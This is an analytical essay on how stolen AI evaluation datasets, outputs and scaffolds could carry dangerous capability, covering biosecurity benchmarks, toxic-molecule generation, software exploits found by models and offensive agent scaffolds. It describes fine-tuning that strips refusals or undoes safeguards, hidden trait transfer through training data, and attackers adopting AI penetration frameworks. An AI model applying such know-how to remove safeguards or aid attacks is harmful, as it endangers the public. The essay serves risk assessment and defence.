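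Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that Evo 2 regained some of the filtered knowledge after a little fine-tuning. Some had remained in the model all along, and the researchers could detect it before any fine-tuning. They also think the model's predictions are too weak for reliable misuse. In one test, the predictions correlated with the real effects of mutations at only about 0.2.

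These experiments support a weak form of the argument's third step, since a small, well-chosen dataset restored some capability. They also show why the source of the data matters. Black and colleagues used public sequences, so someone who stole their dataset would gain little more than a convenient selection. Laboratory measurements of what a change to a virus does are harder to get, and Bloomfield and colleagues place them higher in their proposed Biosecurity Data Levels.

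### A model that resisted 300 million tokens

The best evidence against easy transfer comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2026). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering out documents about biology with both peaceful and hostile uses. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the sensitive topics but as well as unfiltered models on general tests.

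The team then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on text about those topics. The models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within several hundred steps. A small dataset is therefore less useful to a thief, at least if the target model was never trained on the subject. A few hundred examples can bring out knowledge that a model already has, but they can't replace the training it missed.

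The Evo 2 results don't necessarily contradict this, because the two sets of experiments measured different things. Black and colleagues tested whether any of the filtered capability could be recovered and found that some could, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how much training it took to undo the filtering. Evo 2 had also been trained on data from viruses that infect bacteria, which may have made recovery easier. A language model has no comparable help in learning a particular fact that was missing from its training data.

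O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 300 million tokens a large amount. An attacker who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to be short of good data rather than compute. The WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the benchmark's contents are fairly harmless. A hazardous equivalent would be harder to assemble. Their experiment shows that training on a dataset may not give a model hazardous capabilities, but the scarcity of good data is a reason to guard any dataset that could.

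Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could use information without any training when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A dataset can therefore serve as reference material. gpt-oss-120b can take in about 131,000 tokens at once, enough for roughly 130 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and a search tool could pick out the relevant ones from a much larger set.

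OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's original training data. That may help explain why Wallace and colleagues credited the browser with so much of the biology gain in their tests, since the model could use it to look up what it had not learned.

### Traits that pass only between related models

Some of what a dataset carries isn't visible in its text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the model on them. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterward. The team calls this subliminal learning.

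In these experiments, the trait passed only between models that shared a starting point or closely matched in behaviour. Training a Qwen model on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, an OpenAI model, did not reliably pass on a preference. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. If two models start from identical weights and one takes a small step of training, then training the other to imitate its outputs moves that second model in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about. The theorem does not cover models that start from different weights.

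Later work has found some transfer between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Llama model trained on the sequences named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen model trained on them did so in 57 to 80%. The paper also cites earlier work in which traits hidden in ordinary prose passed between model families.

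Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning is robust. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights. They found that the effect depended on how many extra weights they trained, and that it vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also usually faded when they changed the standing instructions between training and testing.

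*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model can pass skills to another through training data, as well as mostly harmless preferences such as those for cats and owls. The researchers trained a model to count letters accurately, had it answer ordinary unrelated questions, and trained a copy of the original model on the answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The researchers then tried a skill that the original model lacked completely, predicting the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. Training on ordinary text taught the copy only the format of the answers. The copy learned part of the skill only when trained on the first model's probabilities for each next token.

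The letter-counting result matches the other evidence because the text strengthened an ability the model already had a little of. If a thief uses the dataset to train a newer model from a different family, most of these hidden effects will probably disappear, leaving the part of the dataset that a person can read. If a developer reuses old data to train a close relative of the original model, the hidden effects could survive. The inventory should therefore record which model wrote each synthetic dataset and which base model that model came from. Token probabilities saved during elicitation need a separate entry because they can carry more than the text does.

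### Comparing file sizes

A dataset can be much easier to move than a model because it is smaller. For example, 10,000 training examples of 1,000 tokens each contain 10 million tokens. English text averages about four characters per token, and each character usually takes one byte, so the file is about 40 megabytes. OpenAI's model card lists gpt-oss-120b at 60.8 gibibytes, or about 65.3 gigabytes, which is roughly 1,600 times the size of the dataset.

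The dataset would take about three seconds to copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, while the model would take nearly an hour and a half. A security system that flags very large transfers might catch the model but miss the dataset. The dataset would also fit on any memory stick.

The comparison can exaggerate the difference, though. The original gpt-oss weights are public, so a thief needs only the changes that fine-tuning made to them. If a developer used LoRA, those changes may be in a small separate file. For a 2,880 by 2,880 grid of weights, LoRA at a typical setting trains about 46,000 numbers instead of 8.3 million. Anyone who protects weights because they are large should check whether a small LoRA file is stored with them.

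A small file is easy to steal, but how dangerous it is depends on its contents. Forty megabytes of recipes are as easy to copy as forty megabytes of virology. Even within one subject, size is a poor guide to how much capability a dataset carries. Two sets of 1,000 examples from the same s1 pool produced quite different scores, and 100,000 examples from NuminaMath made a model worse. Forty megabytes is only about ten million tokens, a thirtieth of what O'Brien and colleagues fed to their filtered models.

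### Testing a dataset

A custodian can measure how much capability a dataset would carry into another model, rather than guess. The simplest check, which doesn't require training a model, is to give the best public models good tools, ask them the dataset's questions several times, and count how many they already answer correctly. Refusals are counted separately from wrong answers.

The next check is to train a model on half of the dataset and test it on the other half. If the score on the unseen half rises a lot, the data is mostly bringing out ability the model already had, as the demonstrations did in the password experiments. If the model improves only on the half it trained on, the data is mostly teaching facts. Running the same test on an older and a newer model, as Ye and colleagues did, shows whether the data is gaining or losing value.

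Such a test produces another fine-tuned model and another set of transcripts, which may be hazardous themselves. For the most hazardous material, it may be wiser to skip the training and ask specialists to read a sample. If a test does go ahead, the new model and transcripts belong in the inventory from the start.

Nobody outside OpenAI can run these checks on the gpt-oss datasets, but the datasets' descriptions and the experiments above are enough to sort them roughly by how much capability each would carry into another model.

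| Dataset | What it probably does | Likely value to somebody with a later model |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit-knowledge set from OpenAI and Gryphon | Teaches practical knowledge, some of it perhaps unpublished | High for as long as the knowledge stays unpublished |
| TroubleshootingBench | Built as a test, but would teach unpublished procedures | High if the procedures are hazardous, low if they are benign |
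| Anti-refusal data | Removes refusals without adding knowledge | Lasts as long as developers train models to refuse |
| Protocols with inserted errors | Gives practice in finding mistakes in public procedures | Falls as models get better at the task |
| Browsing data | Brings out skill at web research | Low, since newer models have the skill already |
| Successful hacking runs | Shows how to solve public puzzles | Low |
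| Public biology and chemistry tests | Teaches answers that anyone can download | Very low |

The translation and organic chemistry sets are missing from the table because OpenAI has said too little about them. The tacit-knowledge set's rating depends on how much of its content appears nowhere else, which OpenAI and Gryphon could find out by searching for that content.

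## Assessing outputs: answers, designs and exploits that need no model

Whoever steals a dataset still has to study it or train a model on it, but a finished output may be ready to use. Someone who copies a working exploit or a correct laboratory procedure produced during elicitation doesn't need the model or an account, and doesn't have to know how to word a request.

A developer's filters and account bans don't affect an answer that somebody has already saved. It may also have taken a lot of work to get. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would have needed hundreds of attempts per puzzle to solve most of its hacking challenges, and anyone who copies a successful attempt doesn't have to repeat the failed ones.

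Most raw outputs are not very dangerous, because they mix right and wrong answers worded with equal confidence. An expert could sort them but has less need of them. A novice can't tell which are right, and testing them by experiment in biology or chemistry is slow and sometimes dangerous. This protection disappears when somebody grades the outputs, which evaluators often have to do to get a result.

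### What grading adds: the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3, consists of 1,010 questions and requests about attacks with bacteria. They cover planning as well as biology, and the team chose ones that ordinary web searches answer badly. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot test of the benchmark on one open-source model. The researchers set aside refusals and obvious nonsense, such as responses that confused the bacterium brucella with Brussels sprouts, which left 942 pairs of prompts and responses.

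Fifteen experts then rated the responses. Some had doctoral-level training in microbiology or a related science, and others knew about biodefence or the covert operations of terrorists and states. Each expert rated 200 to 400 pairs, so a typical response had three to six ratings. The team took the median and threw out ratings far from it.

Three of the scales ran from 0 to 10. On the accuracy scale, a 6 meant the response was mostly accurate but had at least one significant error, and an 8 meant it had only minor errors. On the completeness scale, an 8 meant the response included every essential step. On the third scale, which the team called safety, higher scores meant greater danger, and a 10 meant the response would very probably harm society if it became public.

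| Scale | Average | Responses at 6 or above | Responses at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger if made public | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Errors were less common than one might expect, but they add up over a long task. If someone needed ten answers and picked each at random from a set in which 62.8% were good, all ten would be good about 1% of the time. The real odds could be better, since even a novice would catch some mistakes.

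A novice may not notice missing steps either, and these were more common than errors. The experts estimated an average 81% chance that an ordinary user would accept a response without trying again or looking elsewhere, although only 13% of the responses included every essential step.

Only about nine of the 942 responses reached 8 on all three scales. Someone who stole only the responses would have to search through them all for those nine, probably without knowing what a good one looks like. But the team compiled the ratings in a spreadsheet, and someone who also stole that could sort the responses by score and find the nine in seconds.

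Ackerman and colleagues also combined the ratings into a single risk score. The two main parts of the formula are five times the danger rating and half the product of accuracy and completeness. An accurate response with large gaps therefore scores low on the second part. A response rated 9 for accuracy and 3 for completeness gets 13.5 points for that part, while one rated 9 for both gets 40.5. The paper prints a multiplication sign between the two parts, but this is probably a misprint for a plus. The average ratings give about 34.5 if the parts are added, close to the reported average of 32.8, but hundreds if they are multiplied. Adding also gives a maximum of 100 before adjustments.

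The team counted 124 responses above the lower of its two thresholds for this score, but the 10.1% in its results table would be only about 95 responses. It recommends that a developer study the responses above this threshold first when deciding what to fix. A list of the most dangerous responses would be just as useful to an attacker, and the team did not publish it.

### How the B3 team lowered the hazard

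The benchmark's questions call for long written responses, and an expert has to judge each one. There is no answer key, so someone who stole the questions would not get the answers. Ackerman and colleagues say this lowered the hazard enough for them to name high-risk bacteria in one version. Another version has a placeholder for each bacterium's name, which users fill in themselves. The researchers also withheld the model's name, because it refused so few requests that publicising its performance could be an information hazard.

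These precautions protect the blank benchmark better than they protect the pilot's results. Many of the 942 responses are about named bacteria, so the placeholder doesn't help there. A response that experts rated highly for accuracy and completeness is more or less the missing answer key. Somebody could also train another model on the best responses.

Withholding the model's name helps only a little, because few models were both open-source and comparable to the leading ones of the time. Anyone who guessed correctly and had the questions could produce similar responses for very little money. To reproduce the ratings, they would have to find their own experts and get at least 3,000 judgements from them. In this case, the spreadsheet of ratings probably deserves more protection than the responses.

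A more recent benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), measures how agents perform on biosecurity tasks and when they refuse. It released only two paired examples and keeps the full set of 107 evaluations under restricted access.

### Forty thousand molecules that nobody made

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the American drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a conference talk on how its technology could be misused. The company had a model that designed new drug molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. For the talk, its researchers used the model to look for toxic molecules instead.

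In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' criteria. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published an account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They withheld details of their method from readers but made them available to the reviewers. Ekins adds in his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that Spiez approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers cut more details after the authors had censored it themselves. The journal accidentally released the paper before telling the authors.

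The 40,000 molecules are ungraded output. The software had scored them, but a predicted toxicity is only a guess until somebody makes and tests the substance. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, notes that nobody had made or tested any of them, and that the experiment showed only how easily someone could redirect such a model. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes the weapons researcher Margaret Kosal, who describes a "huge gap" between predicting a molecule and making it. She adds that making and safely handling a chemical weapon is hard even for known agents, and harder for new ones whose properties nobody has studied.

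Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objects that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. This is a good argument about marginal risk, because the only entries on the list certain to work are those chemists already knew. A laboratory could change this by testing a few dozen of the new ones, and a short list of confirmed results would be much more dangerous than the original 40,000.

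Urbina and colleagues noted that they could easily erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to create them again. A similar team could regenerate the list of molecules in an afternoon, so the details of the method needed more protection than the list did. The researchers and the journal seem to have agreed, since they cut those details.

### A bomb design from the open literature

The problem of what to do with a dangerous design is much older than AI. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one using only unclassified literature. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment and wanted to know how hard the task would be for a country without access to secrets. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. According to the National Security Archive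 (2025), an American research group that published newly declassified records of the project, the physicists finished their design in December 1966 after three person-years of work. They staged a hypothetical test of it the following April.

The physicists held security clearances even though they weren't allowed to see any secrets. Under a principle known as "born classified", American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody creates it, whatever its sources. The laboratory could tell outsiders only that the physicists had succeeded and that they had used nothing but open sources.

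The managers were careful not to grade the work while it was under way. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a facial expression might have told them whether an idea was right. They didn't learn whether their design would work until after their final briefing at Livermore. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, then told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima bomb. His assessment didn't change the drawings, but anyone who stole them afterwards and knew what he had said would also have known that an expert thought the design would work.

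The endorsement was limited. The Nuclear Museum quotes a critique by two Livermore scientists whose more detailed calculations differed from some of the physicists' calculations. Heavy redactions make it hard to tell how serious the differences were.

When the National Security Archive published the records in January 2025, almost 58 years after the hypothetical test, government reviewers were still withholding most of the technical content. They also withheld the list of public books and articles that the physicists had used. Each item was harmless enough to be in a library, but the list would show a reader which publications had helped.

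Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that the summary report attracted attention because it was an official study suggesting that nuclear weapon design had essentially no secrets left. However, the three physicists were unusually able. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. A country would also need plutonium. An appendix to the report estimated that a production plant would cost about $60 million to build and roughly $10 million a year to run. A stolen design would have saved a government some years of skilled work, but wouldn't have let a small group with no plutonium build a bomb.

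### Mythos Preview and software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits for them. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially limited access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical systems. An attacker without access to the model could still have used the flaws it had already found. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues believed thousands of these to be of high or critical severity (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of all the flaws the model had found.

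These outputs were much easier to grade than answers about biology. Many of the flaws were errors in how a program uses memory, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. Anthropic had earlier reported 112 such bugs in the Firefox browser, found by a less capable model, and all were real. Human experts also checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anyone who stole the whole collection could therefore have trusted most of the ratings and started with the worst flaws.

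The findings could also help people who know little about security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. Someone who stole that exploit would not have needed to prompt the model.

Anthropic reported flaws privately to the software's maintainers and described most of the findings only in general terms, without naming the software. This made its claims hard to check, so Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic commitments, which let someone withhold a document now and prove later that they already had it.

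A commitment works roughly like a fingerprint. A public formula called a hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but it is practically impossible to recover the document from the string or to find a different document that gives the same string. Anthropic listed 15 of these strings, each for a report or a working demonstration of an attack. It promised to publish the documents once the usual disclosure process was over, and no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline would have been August 20, 2026.

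Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a commitment proves nothing about a document's contents, and that the files could be empty. Short or predictable documents can also be guessed. If an evaluator committed to the word "yes", anyone could run "yes" through the formula and see whether the strings matched. Adding a long random number to the document prevents this.

The method suits software because the document will eventually be safe to publish. A document describing a dangerous biological procedure may never be safe to publish, so an evaluator would have to show it privately to a cleared reviewer, who could check it against the published string.

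### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic publicly described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targeted a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that neither attack affected any production system.

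Outsiders can confirm the HAWK attack more easily than the AES one. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see within hours that it recovers the keys. The AES result needs more expert checking. Even a computer-checked proof can require an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

The next discovery did affect systems in use, and the companies handled it differently. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of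 discovery. The dates could help an outsider work out which models were strong enough to find the weaknesses and how long the work took.

Three days earlier, US agencies had confirmed that the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use. Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* reported no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders could learn from the confirmation that a method existed, but not what it was. Bostrom called this an idea hazard. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a further hint from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince told people to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very widely used families of methods.

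The warning was probably worth the hint it gave, because companies can't replace their cryptography in secret and few would hurry to do so without a reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to newer standards, which rest on different mathematics, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

### How long an output stays dangerous

| Output | What makes it less useful | What the holder can still do |
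|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a software flaw | Users install a repair | Attack machines that nobody has updated |
| Attack on an encryption method | Systems switch to a different method | Decrypt messages recorded before the switch |
| Chemical or biological method that works | Treatments, detection and controls on materials | Use the method wherever those are missing |
| Nuclear weapon design | Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium | Build the weapon if the materials become available |

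It is clearer when an exploit stops being dangerous than when an answer or design does, because an exploit stops working once the flaw is patched. But users install a patch over the weeks or years after the developer publishes it. In the meantime, the patch can help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview little more than the public identifiers of some patched flaws, and it wrote working exploits without help. One took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Such work used to take a skilled person days or weeks for each flaw.

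An exploit in an evaluator's archive is still hazardous on the day a patch is released, though less exclusive because others can now work out the same attack. It becomes fairly harmless only when few vulnerable machines remain. Machines running software that nobody maintains may never get a patch.

Repairs can also take much longer than the usual disclosure period. In a sharply critical June report, flyingpenguin (2026) counted 23,019 vulnerabilities that Mythos had reported but only 75 fixes that Anthropic had shown. If most of the others were real and still open, an archive of findings from April would have been almost as useful by summer.

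An attack on cryptography can expose messages sent before it was discovered as well as after. In the advisory that Tsai quotes, the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If somebody recorded a company's messages in 2025, switching to a new encryption method in 2027 won't protect those messages. The attack stays useful until the recorded secrets no longer matter, which might be days for a password and decades for a medical record. The attack may also improve in the meantime, as researchers mentioned in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) expect.

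Chemical and biological methods have no comparable expiry date, because nobody can patch human physiology. A vaccine or tighter controls on ingredients may make a particular method less useful, but a custodian can't count on either arriving by a certain year. A correct and complete answer stays correct, but a poor or incomplete one loses value once a newer public model can give a better one, because a thief then has no reason to steal it.

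### Whether somebody else would find it anyway

An obvious objection is that secrecy achieves little, because others could rediscover much of the material. Several of the cases above partly support this. The Nth Country physicists used only open literature, and Urbina and colleagues used public data and methods similar to freely available software. Two companies separately found weaknesses in cryptography within months of each other, though they haven't disclosed whether the weaknesses were the same. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that others besides American laboratories are doing such research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

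The reply is most convincing when the person looking is well resourced. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes between laypeople, committed small groups such as the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and states. A state may be able to rebuild a withheld dataset or model, so withholding it can only slow the state down, but a small group may be unable to rebuild it at all. Livermore's experiment showed that a government with good physicists could manage without secret information, but it did not show that a few amateurs could.

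For software flaws, the reply is getting stronger as more models can find them. flyingpenguin reports that independent teams reproduced Anthropic's best-known Mythos findings with ordinary commercial and open-weight models, for much less money. However, Anthropic had already publicised those findings, so the teams at least knew there was something to look for.

Knowing where to look for a flaw can save a lot of money. Anthropic's most serious finding in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though that also paid for several dozen other findings. Someone who learned exactly where to look might have found the flaw for roughly one four-hundredth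 of the total.

A custodian who wants to know how easily others could rediscover an output should therefore count the money and effort spent on the whole search, including failed attempts and the time experts spent checking results. Counting only the successful attempt makes almost any output look easy to find again.

Even when rediscovery is likely, a delay can be valuable if defenders use it. Keeping a software flaw secret for a few months may give the developer enough time to write a fix and get people to install it. The same delay helps less with a biological method, unless somebody is using the time to develop a treatment or tighten controls. Such a method may need protection for decades, and the chance that somebody else will find it grows over that time.

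The reply is weakest where an output includes knowledge that computing can't regenerate. Anyone with a similar model could produce another 40,000 toxic molecules, but learning which ones work would take a laboratory and people willing to handle the chemicals. Similarly, the B3 responses would be easy to replace, unlike the experts' ratings of them. An inventory should therefore record whether anybody has checked each output, how they did it and who knows the result. If an untested design later passes a test, its hazard rating needs to change that day, even though the file is the same.

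## Assessing scaffolds: software that works with other models

Unlike an exploit, a scaffold is useless without a model, but its holder can keep switching to better models. Much of the code in a typical scaffold is ordinary software that anyone could download, so the danger of a particular scaffold depends on what its developers added.

### What a scaffold contains

Suppose a calendar program fails an automatic test because it rejects meetings on 29 February. A language model only reads and writes text, so it can't open the program's files by itself. A scaffold gives the model tools. When the model writes a request to open a file, change a line or run the tests, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

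The scaffold may also break the job into steps, telling the model to reproduce the failure, find the faulty code, write a repair and rerun all the tests. Its memory might be a list of repairs the model has already tried. Its retry and selection rules might be to request five repairs, keep the one that passes the most tests and stop after 50 steps. *Beyond the Model* (2026), which like many papers calls a scaffold a "harness", lists similar parts for software repair.

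Some scaffolds are very simple. METR (2026) describes one called ReAct, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In METR's more elaborate Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

Because a scaffold and a model exchange text, switching models usually takes little work. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, switching takes one configuration change. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered records, ran nine models from four companies in the same five scaffolds. Some models work better with particular scaffolds. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

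### An experiment on 40 simulated networks

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, measured how much a scaffold adds to attacks that must pass through several computers. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, each with valuable data or key machines as targets. Claude Sonnet 4 attacked every network under two conditions. In one, it had a plain command line and a prompt the team wrote with an expert. In the other, it had Incalmo, a scaffold of about 8,000 lines of code that let the model plan in broad steps while ordinary programs carried them out.

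The model had five attempts of up to 75 minutes each at every network under each condition. A network counted as a success if the model reached at least one target in at least one attempt. The team then removed parts of Incalmo and repeated the test on smaller sets of networks.

| Version | Model | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command line | Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 networks |
| Complete Incalmo | Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
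| Complete Incalmo | Ten models, some of them small | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Incalmo without the broad steps | The same ten models | 0 of 10 |
| Incalmo with the model doing the work of its programs | Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

The measure of success is generous, but Incalmo also did well by stricter ones. It reached a target in all five attempts on 28 of the networks and captured every target on nine. Successful attacks cost at most $15. In nine of ten networks, small models with Incalmo did better than large models without it, so in this experiment the scaffold mattered more than model size.

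The networks had no defenders, and the attacks used only known flaws. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says in its summary of an early version of the study that the team built some of the tools with these particular networks in mind. Someone would have to add new tools to threaten real networks.

The choice of models was also narrower than the table suggests. Singer and colleagues got meaningful results only from closed models, which run on their developers' servers. They couldn't test OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5 because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks. A thief would have run into the same obstacles in 2025, though open-weight models have improved a lot since then.

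### Attackers who adopted testing tools

Software that security testers use to attack systems with the owner's permission works just as well without permission. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported on HexStrike AI, a new testing framework that directs more than 150 specialised agents. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) describes dark-web discussions, within hours of the release, about using the framework on recently discovered flaws. Participants claimed that it saved them time. According to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, a Check Point director posted screenshots of messages by "alleged threat actors".

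The claims became stronger as they spread. A Check Point Research bulletin stated as fact that the tool cut exploitation time from days to minutes. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, real breaches resulted. Screenshots of people discussing a tool can't establish either claim.

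The evidence from late 2026 is much better, because investigators examined actual break-ins. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reported intrusions by attackers using ARTEX and similar testing frameworks. Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reported that attackers using another open-source framework, Cairn, gained access to or obtained data from 10 of at least 19 organisations they targeted.

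Microsoft investigated an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attackers read subscriber records and compromised three more servers within 13 minutes. The hacked machines had been communicating with an address that hosted a control panel for CyberStrikeAI, an open-source testing platform. The attackers also changed their approach repeatedly after failures, which suggests that an AI was adapting the attack. But Microsoft cautioned that the connection to CyberStrikeAI doesn't show how the attackers carried out each action or how much of the work they left to the AI, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

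It is also unclear how much the tools helped, because a real break-in has no comparison group. The attackers who breached 10 organisations with Cairn might have breached eight by hand, or none. The tools may also be easy to detect, despite these successes. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces, which would be a disadvantage on a network with defenders.

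ThreatBook, the Chinese security company that had bought CyberStrikeAI in September, withdrew the open-source version at the end of November because of the abuse. By then users had made more than 1,300 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, and The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) found independent copies still available. The attackers in Microsoft's case had already replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX.

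HexStrike, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI were public releases, so these cases are evidence that attackers will adopt a useful scaffold, but not that they need one from an evaluator. Attackers can also write their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes spies who built a framework from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and tools that connect to it through an open standard. A stolen general-purpose scaffold would add little to what such people already have, though one containing expert knowledge that the public scaffolds lack could add a lot.

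### Why many people publish them

Defenders use the same tools to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and hiring human testers is expensive. Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code partly for this reason, after telling the leading model providers about their results. They argue that similar tools have helped defenders more than attackers. This argument is most convincing where defenders can quickly fix the flaws they find, but they often could not quickly fix those that Claude Mythos Preview found.

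Publishing a scaffold also lets other researchers check a result, which is hard if they can't run the same software. Evaluators still disagree about how much to publish. But if a scaffold has been public for a year, restricting the evaluator's own copy won't reduce the risk much.

### How much scaffolds add to current models

A scaffold scores higher with a better model. In tests of software repair, the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). However, anyone can connect the new model to a public scaffold, so the marginal risk from a stolen scaffold depends on how much better it is than the public ones.

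That advantage may be shrinking. In the same survey, GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Several other comparisons from 2026 also found small effects:

- For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), researchers ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task.
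- METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. Neither did significantly better than in METR's own general scaffolds.
- In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored lower on average in scaffolds made specifically for them than in mini-SWE-agent.

The choice of scaffold can still make a large difference to how much text a model processes per solved task. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold difference.

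Other results, however, suggest that strong models can still benefit from scaffolds. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites Starace's comparison of five models on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, in which changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points. The most capable model gained the most on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra also scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a custom adapter.

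These findings are easier to reconcile given which scaffolds the researchers compared. Most of the coding studies compared good general-purpose scaffolds that usually offer much the same tools, so they provide little evidence about the value of software written for one kind of task. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) includes an older, more relevant example. GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a benchmark called CORE-Bench with a scaffold made for that benchmark, but only 6.7% with a general one.

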